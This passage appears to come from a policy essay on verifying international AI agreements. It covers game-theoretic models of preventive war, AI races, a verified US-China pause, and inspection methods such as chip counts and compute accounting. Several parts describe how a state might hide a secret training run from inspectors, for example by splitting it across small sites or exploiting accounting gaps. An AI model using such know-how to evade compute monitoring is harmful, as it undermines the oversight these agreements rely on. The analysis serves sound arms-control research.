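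For example, suppose the first state has a 90 per cent chance of winning a war now, but would have only a 50 per cent chance once its rival has the weapon. War costs each side 10 per cent of the stakes in every period, and both value the next period at 90 per cent of the present one. With these invented numbers, the first state attacks if its rival has more than an 11 per cent chance of getting the weapon in each period. If the first state's chance of winning fell only to 60 per cent, the threshold would be 22 per cent.

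A weapons programme usually becomes more likely to succeed as it advances. A state that is willing to attack may therefore prefer to watch and wait, because it can put off war until its rival is close to succeeding. The risk is that the rival succeeds earlier than expected. Bas and Coe think this helps explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear programme in the late 1940s. American leaders expected the Soviets to need much longer to build a bomb, and the first Soviet test in 1949 surprised them.

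Close monitoring can make an attack more likely. If a state sees every step of its rival's progress, it will know when the rival is one step from success, which is when it has most reason to attack. If it sees nothing, the rival's success could seem possible in any of many years, and an attack may never seem urgent. A state developing a dangerous technology therefore has good reason to hide its progress. Bas and Coe add in a footnote that such a state may want to prove to inspectors that its progress is slow, because the proof could prevent an attack, but that it should reveal fast progress later or not at all.

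Debs and Monteiro conclude that transparency keeps the peace, while Bas and Coe conclude that it can lead to an attack. They disagree because they make different assumptions about whether the watched state can stop building weapons. In Debs and Monteiro's model, that state can choose not to build them. Bas and Coe assume that whether a weapons program succeeds is a matter of chance, and that states cannot monitor an arms-control agreement well enough to prevent cheating.

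The risk of attack therefore depends greatly on what AI inspectors report. If they report whether a state has kept below a compute limit, the state can protect itself by staying below it. Regular updates on how close its permitted research had come to superintelligence would instead help its rival decide when to attack.

The United States and China are competing for a technology that neither has yet. Bas and Coe also consider this case. War can break out before either side has the weapon if one expects the other to benefit more from it, especially if it also expects a war once one of them has it. They suggest that Israel's nuclear programme contributed to the Six-Day War of 1967 in this way, though that reading is controversial. They also argue that uncertainty about what the next technology will do makes such early wars less likely, and there is a lot of uncertainty about what AI will do.

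### An illustration: alarms and attack

A small example with invented numbers shows how inspection can either prevent an attack or cause one. A government suspects that its rival is cheating on an AI limit. Let *p* be the probability it gives to this. (In the stag hunt, *p* stood for the chance that the rival was holding back.) An attack costs *c* and is certain to stop any cheating. If the government does not attack and the rival is cheating, it loses *L*. Waiting therefore has an expected cost of *pL*, and the government attacks when

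*p* > *c*/*L*.

Suppose *p* is 20 per cent, and inspectors detect 60 per cent of cheats but also raise false alarms for 5 per cent of honest states. Out of 100 such rivals, inspectors would catch 12 of the 20 cheats and raise false alarms for 4 of the 80 honest states. Twelve of the 16 alarms would be correct, so an alarm raises the government's estimate of the probability of cheating from 20 to 75 per cent. Of the 84 rivals with a clean report, 8 would be cheating, so a clean report lowers the estimate to about 9.5 per cent.

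A nervous government, for which *c*/*L* is 0.15, is certain to attack without inspectors, because 20 per cent is already above its threshold. With inspectors, it attacks only after an alarm, so the probability of an attack falls from 100 to 16 per cent. A calmer government, for which *c*/*L* is 0.30, would not attack on suspicion alone but would attack after an alarm, so inspection raises the probability of an attack from zero to 16 per cent.

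The calmer government would still want the inspections. If *L* is 100 and *c* is 30, inspection reduces that government's expected loss from 20 to 12.8, because the government can now stop most cheats. An honest rival might be less keen, since its risk of being attacked would rise from zero to 5 per cent.

The calculation so far assumes that inspection does not change how often rivals cheat. Suppose instead that the fear of getting caught reduces *p* to 5 per cent before the inspectors arrive. The probability of an alarm then falls to 7.75 per cent, but about 61 per cent of alarms are false, compared with 25 per cent before, because fewer states are cheating and slightly more are honest. An alarm now raises the estimated probability of cheating to only about 39 per cent, which is still high enough for both governments to attack.

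The table shows the probability of an attack for these two governments and three others.

| *c*/*L* | No inspection, *p* = 20% | Inspection, *p* still 20% | Inspection deters cheating, *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 100% | 7.75% |
| 0.15 | 100% | 16% | 7.75% |
| 0.30 | 0% | 16% | 7.75% |
| 0.50 | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Inspection prevents some attacks that governments would have launched on suspicion, but it also leads some governments to attack when they would otherwise have waited. The very nervous government in the top row ignores a clean report unless cheating was unlikely to begin with. The government in the bottom row does not attack even after an alarm, so inspection makes no difference in its case.

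An agreement could be safest in the case shown in the row for 0.50, where cheating is so rare that the government does not attack when it gets an alarm. But then something other than fear of attack must keep cheating rare, such as sanctions or benefits that the rival would lose by cheating.

Fear of attack cannot deter all cheating, even when the government's threshold is 0.30. If fewer than about 3.4 per cent of rivals cheated, an alarm would no longer raise the government's belief that a rival was cheating above 30 per cent. The government would then stop acting on alarms, and cheating would become safe again. The same cycle keeps both sides unpredictable in Debs and Monteiro's model.

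### Concealment, second looks and stubborn suspicions

Real cheats would try to hide, and restrictions on inspectors would make that easier. If concealment cut the detection rate from 60 to 20 per cent, a clean report would lower the nervous government's estimate of the chance that its rival was cheating only from 20 to about 17 per cent, and the government would still attack. Inspectors would have to catch at least a third of cheats to reassure it. Limited checks can therefore fail to reassure a government and still produce false alarms.

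The example also allows only one inspection, whereas a real agreement would probably provide for a second after an alarm. Repeating the same check would not help much, because the government would still think cheating 56 per cent likely after a clean second report. If the alarm instead gave inspectors wider access, so that they could detect 95 per cent of cheats with the same rate of false alarms, a clean second report would lower that estimate to about 14 per cent, just below the nervous government's threshold. An honest state's risk of attack would fall from 5 per cent to 0.25 per cent, as long as the second check did not repeat the first one's mistakes and was finished within the response window.

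Routine inspections would catch more cheats over time, but they would also produce more false alarms. If the chance of a false alarm were 5 per cent each month, an honest state would have a 46 per cent chance of at least one in a year. An agreement that treated each alarm as grounds for force would be very dangerous, even if inspectors were usually right.

The example also leaves out bargaining. The government can only attack or do nothing, while Fearon's argument suggests that there is nearly always a settlement that both sides would prefer to an attack. The rival could shut down the suspicious data centre or give up some of its chips. Such options should make an attack after an alarm less likely than the table shows. They also give the accusing state a reason to exaggerate its suspicions, since it might get concessions from a rival that has done nothing wrong.

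Inspection could also lower the cost of attacking. If inspectors learned enough about a rival's sites to reduce *c*/*L* from 0.30 to 0.08, the calmer government would attack even after a clean report. The rival would have been safer refusing the inspectors entry.

The least reliable number in the example is probably *p*. Friedman observes in *War and Chance* that the most important judgements of uncertainty in international politics tend to be the most subjective. One past error he lists is the overestimated chance that Saddam Hussein was pursuing weapons of mass destruction in 2003. If a government initially put the chance that its rival was cheating at 50 per cent, a clean report from the original inspectors would lower that estimate only to about 30 per cent. That is twice the nervous government's threshold, so that government would attack a rival that had just passed inspection.

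## Models of AI races and verified pauses

Knowing about a rival's progress can affect how carefully a state develops AI, as well as whether it attacks. Two models of technology races are about whether this knowledge makes a race safer. The disaster in both is an accident that harms everyone, such as losing control of an AI, and neither includes war. They are relevant here because racing is one alternative to an agreement and inspectors may reveal each side's progress.

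### Does knowing a rival's progress make a race safer?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the enmity between the teams, so at an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

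The larger µ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. The teams may know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everybody's. For two teams, the paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity | µ | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | Both capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
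| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The race is safest when neither team knows how capable either team is. Each then has an even chance of winning without cutting corners, so cutting them would often spoil its own success. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when the other team is even weaker. If both capabilities are known, the leader cuts corners whenever its rival is close behind, and when µ is large, close races are more common than races between two weak teams. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams should sometimes keep what they know secret, though they note in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

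In that model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. If two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp[−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)]),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race, or how much a small lead matters. Suppose two states are evenly matched and one lowers its safety level by 0.1. If *m* is 1, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 52 per cent, which is hardly worth the danger. If *m* is 6, it rises to 65 per cent.

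In the paper's main example, a race in which both sides know each other's capabilities is safer than one in which each knows only its own if the race's decisiveness, *m*, is below 6, but more dangerous if *m* is above 6. A state that learns it is far behind may give up, and one that learns it is far ahead can be more careful. But two states that learn they are close both have reason to neglect safety, and that reason grows stronger as the race becomes more decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as a technology matures and researchers can predict what extra effort will achieve. Openness would then be most dangerous near the end of a race, when governments would probably be most anxious to inspect each other.

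Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical examples are less convincing than their mathematics. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force already believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented the race by credibly sharing the truth. But the United States learned the truth in 1961 and kept building, reaching more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

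Neither model lets the two sides make an agreement. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information could play a different role if states could make one, because each could then make its behaviour depend on the other's. For example, Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, describe a pact in which the trailing state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Inspectors of a pause would also report whether the rival is still pausing, rather than how capable it is.

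### A plan for a verified pause

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2040*, a detailed plan for such a pause. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, depicted an uncontrolled race, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance had read it. *AI 2040* is subtitled "Plan A" because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

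In the timetable summarized by Gan (2026) in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035, and restart in 2040. Each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited facilities and make their research transparent. The pause is temporary partly because, according to *A short summary of AI 2040*, a longer one would give a secret defector more chance of building superintelligence.

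To enforce the deal, the plan has each country put its data centres where the other can destroy them. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, and the chips would stop working without regular permission from the other side.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks what a pause like this needs for both countries to join voluntarily and keep to it. His answer relies on each country restarting its own programme if it catches the other cheating, not on threats to destroy anything.

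### The two limits on monitoring

Gan's game has a leader and a follower. If they agree to pause, both stop improving their AI but continue safety research, and each then decides whether to comply or advance in secret. His main example gives the outcomes these values:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1 each |

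The values are calculated from an assumed 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Survival is assumed to be worth 1 to each country and control of the technology another 4, which they share equally unless one of them breaks out successfully. Pausing lowers a country's payoff by 0.2. A pause by both is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5, to each country.

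Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries race. With monitoring, inspectors discover a secret programme at a steady average rate of *m* findings a month. If they find it within the response window, the other country restarts and both get 1, as in an ordinary race. The threat to restart is credible because the country would get only 0.6 if it kept waiting.

Monitoring must at least be good enough to deter cheating. Compared with complying, cheating gains 0.7 if it is not detected in time and loses 1.5 if it is, so it stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent. The follower's response window at the start of the pause is 12 months, so inspectors must detect cheating at a rate of at least 0.0319 per month. At that rate, they would take 31 months on average to discover a secret programme.

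Consent sets the upper limit. Monitoring at rate *m* costs each country 27*m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from mutual restraint. The most they can afford is 0.0556 findings a month. In general, with *C* for mutual restraint, *T* for a successful breakout, *R* for mutual racing, *w* for the response window and η for the cost of monitoring, an agreement is possible when some *m* satisfies

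ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)] / *w* ≤ *m* ≤ (*C* − *R*)/η

for both countries. It is possible but not certain, since two countries that each expect the other to cheat will still both race.

The 32 per cent figure is good news for verification because fairly weak inspections can remove the incentive to cheat. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Gan points out that lowering this success rate takes more monitoring. To hold it to 10 per cent, inspectors would need about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what the countries are willing to pay for.

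A government that fears for its survival may care more about this 68 per cent than about its rival's incentives. Such weak monitoring would also do little to reduce existing suspicion. If a government thought its rival was 20 per cent likely to be cheating, a year without a finding would lower that estimate only to about 15 per cent.

### Why the response window shrinks

A follower advances partly by its own research and partly by copying the leader. Gan models a follower that is six months behind and initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from copying. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy and must rely more on its own slower research, so it needs 12 months to catch up, not six.

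The pause stops capability research but not the construction of data centres. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that a laboratory must quadruple its compute to double its research speed at a given level of capability, so research capacity doubles every year. After two years of compliance, the follower is as far behind as before, but a secret programme would begin with four times the research capacity it would have had at the start of the pause. Copying would be no faster, which is one reason the catch-up time falls by about half instead of by three quarters.

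| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The required monitoring reaches the affordable maximum of 0.0556 at month 18.9, when the window is 6.89 months long. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but each country would rather race than pay for them.

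In Powell's account of preventive war, power shifts visibly from one state to another. Here, the gap between the two countries' AI systems stays the same, but each country has less and less time to react if the other cheats. A government that compared only the two countries' best models would miss this change.

The last few months of the planned 36-month pause in Gan's example are safer in one respect. From about month 31.8, a secret programme could not catch up before the scheduled restart, so the game no longer applies. The unsupported stretch therefore lasts about 13 months. Gan mentions an earlier scheduled restart as one remedy. On his numbers, a pause of just under 26 months would have less than 6.89 months left by month 18.9. It might then avoid the unsupported stretch altogether, if a party that could not catch up before the restart had too little to gain from cheating. He does not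 calculate this case.

Forethought makes a similar objection to Plan A, with much more alarming numbers. Under the plan, compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that every tenfold increase makes an uncontrolled burst of AI self-improvement about five times faster. A burst that would otherwise have taken a year would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Gan's windows are months long because his pause begins much earlier in AI development, lasts only three years, and assumes that extra compute speeds up research less.

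Both arguments suggest limiting the growth of compute as well as research. In Gan's model, the window shrinks only because the follower's research capacity keeps growing. Forethought leans towards freezing hardware first and letting software improve slowly, since governments could add chips later but would find it hard to destroy chips they already had. It acknowledges that software improvements are more likely than hardware to leak to secret projects, and that larger models that reason in readable text are probably safer than smaller ones that do not.

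### What would make a pause last longer or fail sooner

The last supportable date, month 18.9, depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. Halving that cost makes the agreement supportable until month 31.8, the end of the game's range, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. The date falls to month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart its programme after an alarm, and to month 10.9 if it needs two. It also falls to month 10.9 if compute doubles every three months instead of every six.

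Joint safety research helps by making cooperation more valuable. Gan supposes that the follower agrees to match the leader's safety research as long as both comply. In his simulation of a 36-month pause, this agreement cuts the chance of catastrophe by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent. When he applies the same proportional cut to the 10 per cent risk assumed in the game, the value of mutual restraint rises from 2.5 to 2.6, and the last supportable date moves to month 25.5. The countries must also verify the promised research, but the benefit remains unless this verification raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27 per cent.

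Equal compute has the opposite effect. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which the countries would pay for at half the baseline cost but not at the full baseline cost. If the two countries are also equal in capability, one that cheats is ahead from the first day. An agreement then works only if a small lead is not enough to win. It is supportable until month 12.4 if a breakout must cover 12 months of full-speed progress, but it is never supportable if six months of progress is enough.

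This is a problem for Plan A, which would make the two countries more evenly matched. Forethought expects that under the plan China would nearly catch up with the United States in compute, and would catch up in algorithms because everyone would have to publish them. That may make the deal fairer and easier for China to accept, but it would also shorten the response window. If the deal then collapsed, both sides would know that they were close, which is the condition Emery-Xu and colleagues find most dangerous in a decisive race.

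### How much the 18.9-month date is worth

Gan calls the date a conditional boundary, not an estimate of how long a treaty would last. The values he assigns to survival and control are invented, as is the cost of monitoring. He also assumes the follower has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, the date can move up to month 12.4.

The results are more troubling when the game uses the risks from Gan's simulation, in which a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe and cooperation through the 36-month pause carries 2.3 per cent. A race is then so dangerous that the leader would rather tolerate cheating than restart the race, so its threat is empty and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough for the threat to work, but the agreement can then be sustained only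 until month 10.4. If Gan instead lowers the risk of full-speed development from 75 to 25 per cent, cooperation is worth so much less that the agreement fails almost immediately. For the agreement to hold, governments have to fear catastrophe enough to want a pause, but not so much that they are afraid to respond when somebody breaks it.

The model also treats a temporary lead as decisive. In the main scenario, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that waits all 36 months, but the leader still reaches the final level of AI first, at month 39.6. The breakout would therefore matter only if the follower could use its lead before then, perhaps to disable the leader's programme or make threats. Otherwise, the follower would have much less reason to cheat, and the leader much less reason to panic.

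The large safety benefits of a pause also assume that the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other's AI. Under that assumption, a 24-month mutual pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 7 per cent. If the other country's programme instead runs to completion, the chance after the same pause is 79 per cent. Gan's example of how the first country might end the danger is a "defensive intervention". A forcible intervention could be an act of war, so some of the benefit may depend on the kind of conflict that the agreement was meant to prevent.

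### What the model implies for war

No one can attack in Gan's game, so its implications for war must be inferred. The encouraging inference is that a government that discovers a secret programme early can still respond usefully without fighting. Without inspectors, it might learn of the programme only when a restart could no longer help.

Inspectors may also discover a breakout too late. Gan notes that finding one after ten months would be soon enough at the start of the pause but not a year into it, when the follower can catch up in 8.61 months. Suppose, going beyond his model, that a limited strike on the cheat's data centres would be worth 0.8 to the other country. Restarting in time is worth 1 and continuing to wait is worth 0.6, so the country would restart if it could and attack if it could not. At the minimum monitoring rate, inspectors would find 32 per cent of breakouts within the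 first 12 months and another 22 per cent in the following year. Most breakouts found in those two years would lead to a restart, but a large minority would lead to an attack. If a strike were worth less than 0.6, because the cheat would retaliate or had copied its models elsewhere, late discovery would lead to submission instead of war.

Findings in the game are also always true, and Gan lists false findings among the things he leaves out. False findings do limited damage as long as the only response is to restart. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a false alarm turns the pause into a race, whether or not anyone is cheating. The expected gain from cooperation falls from 1.5 to 1.35, and by the same arithmetic the last supportable date moves from month 18.9 to about month 16. The two countries would lose the pause by mistake, but without any bombing. They would then be racing with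 more compute than before they signed, and with whatever motives for preventive attack a race creates.

A false alarm is much more dangerous if the government believes that it is too late to restart and only force is left. The shrinking window makes this more likely because it leaves less time for checking. If inspectors needed three months to confirm a finding and the government needed two months to restart, the government would have seven months to spare at the start of the pause but only about three weeks after two years. Under Forethought's estimate for 2033, a cheat could finish in about two weeks, so a government that waited for a second inspection would probably lose its chance to respond.

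## What AI inspections would reveal and expose

In Gan's model, countries limit monitoring because it is expensive. But even free monitoring could be unwelcome, because the trade-off between transparency and security limits how much inspection a government can safely accept.

### When proof of compliance becomes dangerous

Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that states often refuse to limit their weapons because inspections would show a rival too much. They find fear of cheating, the usual explanation for why states so rarely agree to such limits, incomplete because a state that wants to prove it is not arming can let its rival look.

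In their model, one state might arm in secret, and the other might respond by attacking or building up its own arms. The first state chooses whether to admit inspectors. Inspections make its rival more likely to notice secret arming, but they also help the rival do better in any conflict, because inspectors can pick out targets, recruit sources or discover weaknesses in other forces.

An agreement therefore has to meet two requirements. One is that the checks deter secret arming, which they do if

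δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*W* − *V*) − *k*.

Here τ is the chance of detecting secret arming in a given period, λ is the chance that the arming succeeds in that period, and *k* is the cost of arming. *W* is what the arming state expects from a conflict once it is armed, and *V* is what it gets if its rival catches and punishes it. *S* is what the two sides save by keeping the agreement, and δ is again the weight they give the next period. The right side is the temptation to cheat. The left side is the reward for compliance, multiplied by the chance that a cheating state loses it, either because the rival detects the programme or because the programme succeeds and everyone sees the result.

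The other requirement protects the inspected state. Its rival must not learn so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. The inspected state is also tempted to expel the inspectors and arm openly. If the combined value of giving in to these temptations exceeds the combined value of lasting peace, no division of the benefits of peace can satisfy both states.

For example, suppose lasting peace is worth 10 to the two states together. Without an agreement, the inspecting state would attack, expecting 6 for itself and leaving 2 for its rival. Secret arming reduces the rival's payoff by 0.1 per period and has a 30 per cent chance of success, which would raise its expected payoff in a conflict from 2 to 6. Both states value the next period at 90 per cent of the present one. With these invented numbers, a detection rate of 35 per cent per period is enough to deter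 cheating. If satellites and spies achieve only 20 per cent, inspectors have to raise the rate to 35 per cent. The table shows what happens if inspections also shift the expected result of a conflict in the inspecting state's favour.

| Shift for each extra 10 points of detection | Least detection that deters cheating | Most detection that is safe | Is an agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | No limit | Yes |
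| 0.2 | 46% | 66% | Yes |
| 0.3 | 62% | 50% | No |

In the last row, inspections good enough to reassure one side would also tempt it to attack the other. The minimum level of detection needed rises with the shift in power because a state weakened by inspections has more to gain from arming.

Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections reveal nothing useful for war, as in the top row, an agreement is always possible, however fast a cheat could arm and however slowly its rival would respond. With perfect monitoring, a cheat would do no better than if it had armed without an agreement, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race by complying. A fast breakout in AI would therefore not by itself rule out an agreement. It would require closer monitoring, which is a problem only if the monitoring is dangerous or expensive.

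The model leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman say a modest number would make agreements harder to sustain but would not change the general result. In an online appendix, they show that the main results still hold if both states can arm.

The trade-off is more severe when inspectors must look for small, quick activities that resemble ordinary work, because these require intrusive checks, and when the state keeps other secrets in the same place. The secret may be a weakness, as it was for Britain in the early 1930s. Britain resisted inspections of its armed forces partly because they would have exposed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", and France might then have stopped relying on British protection. A government with fewer working AI chips than its rivals believe it has could have the same reason to refuse a count.

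Careful inspection design can reduce the trade-off. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. Soviet leaders refused, and American officials eventually realized that they could not accept them either. A later American proposal gave inspectors access to only one production facility, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. The two sides signed the treaty in 1987. The restrictions made inspection acceptable to both sides, which is good evidence for the "limited" part of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's condition.

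### Would a superintelligence project stand out?

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) uses two properties, distinguishability and integration, to explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than others. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and it determines how closely inspectors have to look. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use a technology, and it determines how much else inspectors will see.

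Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But it is not very integrated with the rest of a country's military, so an inspector at a reactor learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe think this is why so many states have accepted intrusive nuclear inspections. Navies and merchants, by contrast, used ships for many purposes, but battleships were easy to tell apart from other ships, so spies could check compliance with the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 without inspections.

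Vaynman and Volpe say that technologies that are both hard to distinguish and highly integrated fall into a "dead zone". Of the 24 technologies they studied, five are or were in it: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. States reached almost no agreements to limit these five. The exception, the Biological Weapons Convention, has major verification problems. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up in the dead zone too.

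That forecast goes beyond their data, because they left out technologies that only improve other weapons, and they describe AI as one of these. They also have in mind limits on military AI systems, not on compute, and inspectors would have to examine those systems from the inside to learn what they were for.

Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general would probably fail, but claim that a project to build superintelligence would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and not integrated with the economy. They argue that it would be easy to distinguish because, with present methods, it would need the largest data centres and chips that observers can identify as AI chips. They concede in a footnote that this could change if developers can spread training over many sites, or if better algorithms let them train at a much smaller scale.

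Inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from a hospital's diagnostic software by its size, but not from the next commercial model. A company may train both in the same building, on the same chips and with the same methods, and could switch from one to the other by changing its software. Rockets, by contrast, became easier to tell apart, according to Vaynman and Volpe. In the early 1960s, Soviet missiles and space launchers used the same boosters and launch sites, and American officials thought they would need extensive inspections to distinguish them. A decade later, the missiles were in underground silos and the launchers had grown larger, so the United States stopped asking for inspections. It is hard to name a similar difference between a superintelligence project and an ordinary frontier model.

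Inspectors would visit data centres that may already serve banks, laboratories and the army, although the claim about integration is true of superintelligence, which nobody has built yet. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping military AI work away from the training sites. That would help a good deal, provided governments did it before the inspectors came.

A treaty could avoid much of this difficulty by limiting all very large training runs, whatever their purpose. Inspectors would still have to distinguish training from other heavy uses of chips, such as answering users' questions, but they would not have to tell military projects from civilian ones. Companies, however, would have to give up large commercial runs. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar choice in the years between the world wars. The great powers could have made mechanized armies easier to monitor by banning all motor vehicles,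 but they would have lost civilian vehicles too.

In 2023, Vaynman and Volpe also recommended that states regulate harmful behaviour instead of the technology, though they acknowledged that a victim could then respond only after the damage was done. That would do little to reassure a government that fears a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage. The essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes their more recent proposal for a cartel of leading states and companies, which would require military AI to carry watermarks or run on distinct hardware. This could make some weapons easier to monitor, but anyone running a secret project would have no reason to label its AI.

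### Counting chips and visiting data centres

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to show that declared computing follows the rules, and that nobody is doing large amounts of undeclared computing at known or hidden sites. The working paper covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. The table compares the main checks, with speeds inferred from how each check works, not from test results.

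| Check | What it can show | How soon it could reveal a violation | Readiness | What it may expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and chip counts | How many AI chips a declared site has | At the next count, or sooner with cameras | Could start now | Total computing capacity |
| Data-centre inspection | What the equipment is and how it connects | During a visit | Could start now, given access | Layout, power supply and security |
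| Records of training runs | What the chips have been doing | After inspectors re-run samples | Needs research and trusted computers | Models, data and military work |
| On-chip mechanisms | Where chips are, and perhaps what they run | Possibly within hours | Mostly years away | Chip locations, and perhaps control of the chips |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden projects and false declarations | Unpredictable | Could start soon | Anything the staff know |

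To begin a count, a state declares how many AI chips it has and where they are. Inspectors visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024) say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments could begin this immediately, because access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet.

By counting chips, inspectors can confirm that the declared ones are present, but not that the declaration is complete. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to detect. The supply chain for advanced chips is narrow, so inspectors could compare what the factories make with what the sites hold. This comparison is less reliable for chips sold before tracking began.

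Inspectors also need to decide which sites are too small to inspect. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips at separate sites could together carry out a large training run, so an agreement might have to cover fairly small data centres. That would require more inspectors, who would enter more buildings and could learn more secrets.

A chip count reveals little about what the chips compute. Inspectors who check the equipment in more detail can rule out some uses without reading any code. Chips training a large model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while answering questions in text requires much less. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still serve users efficiently, but the groups could not efficiently train a large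 model together.

This would create a physical difference between permitted and prohibited computing, which AI otherwise lacks. Scher and Thiergart think small changes to existing technology would probably be enough. Inspectors would examine the connections, not the models, so the owner would reveal much less than by handing over its records. The weakness is that a lot of progress may come from work that doesn't need a large training run. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that future agreements may have to cover further training of finished models and the computing that models do while in use.

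### Checking what the chips have done

A stricter agreement might allow some large training runs but not others, and inspectors would then need records. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of everything its chips have done. Inspectors rerun samples of the declared work and compare the results. If the register is accurate, the owner can show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

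Small gaps in accounting for chip use can add up across sites. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 95 per cent of them, 360,000 remain unexplained. A forbidden run that used 5,000 chips for 90 days would need 10.8 million chip-hours, so one site's gap looks harmless. But thirty such sites would together have enough in one month, at least on paper. Inspectors would therefore have to add up the gaps across a whole country and over time, and a state with many legitimate but poorly documented data centres might look suspicious.

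Re-running work also requires handing over at least part of it, including the code and data that a company or an army most wants to protect. Both sides would have to trust the computers that do the checking, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Baker and colleagues suggest building small clusters that both sides can guard. They also discuss network taps, which would record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure signals such as power use. Sensors are less intrusive, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use alone would identify a computation if a government tried to disguise it.

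Inspectors cannot tell from the records of a training run what the resulting model can do. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast AI with nuclear weapons, where inspectors can rely on physical measurements. Under the 1987 missile treaty, for example, they measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from the outside. Inspectors have no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from AI in advance, and research on the inner workings of models has not produced evidence that all experts would accept. Because inspectors can measure hardware, a treaty that limits chips or training compute avoids part of this problem, unlike one that limits dangerous abilities.

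### Building the checks into the hardware

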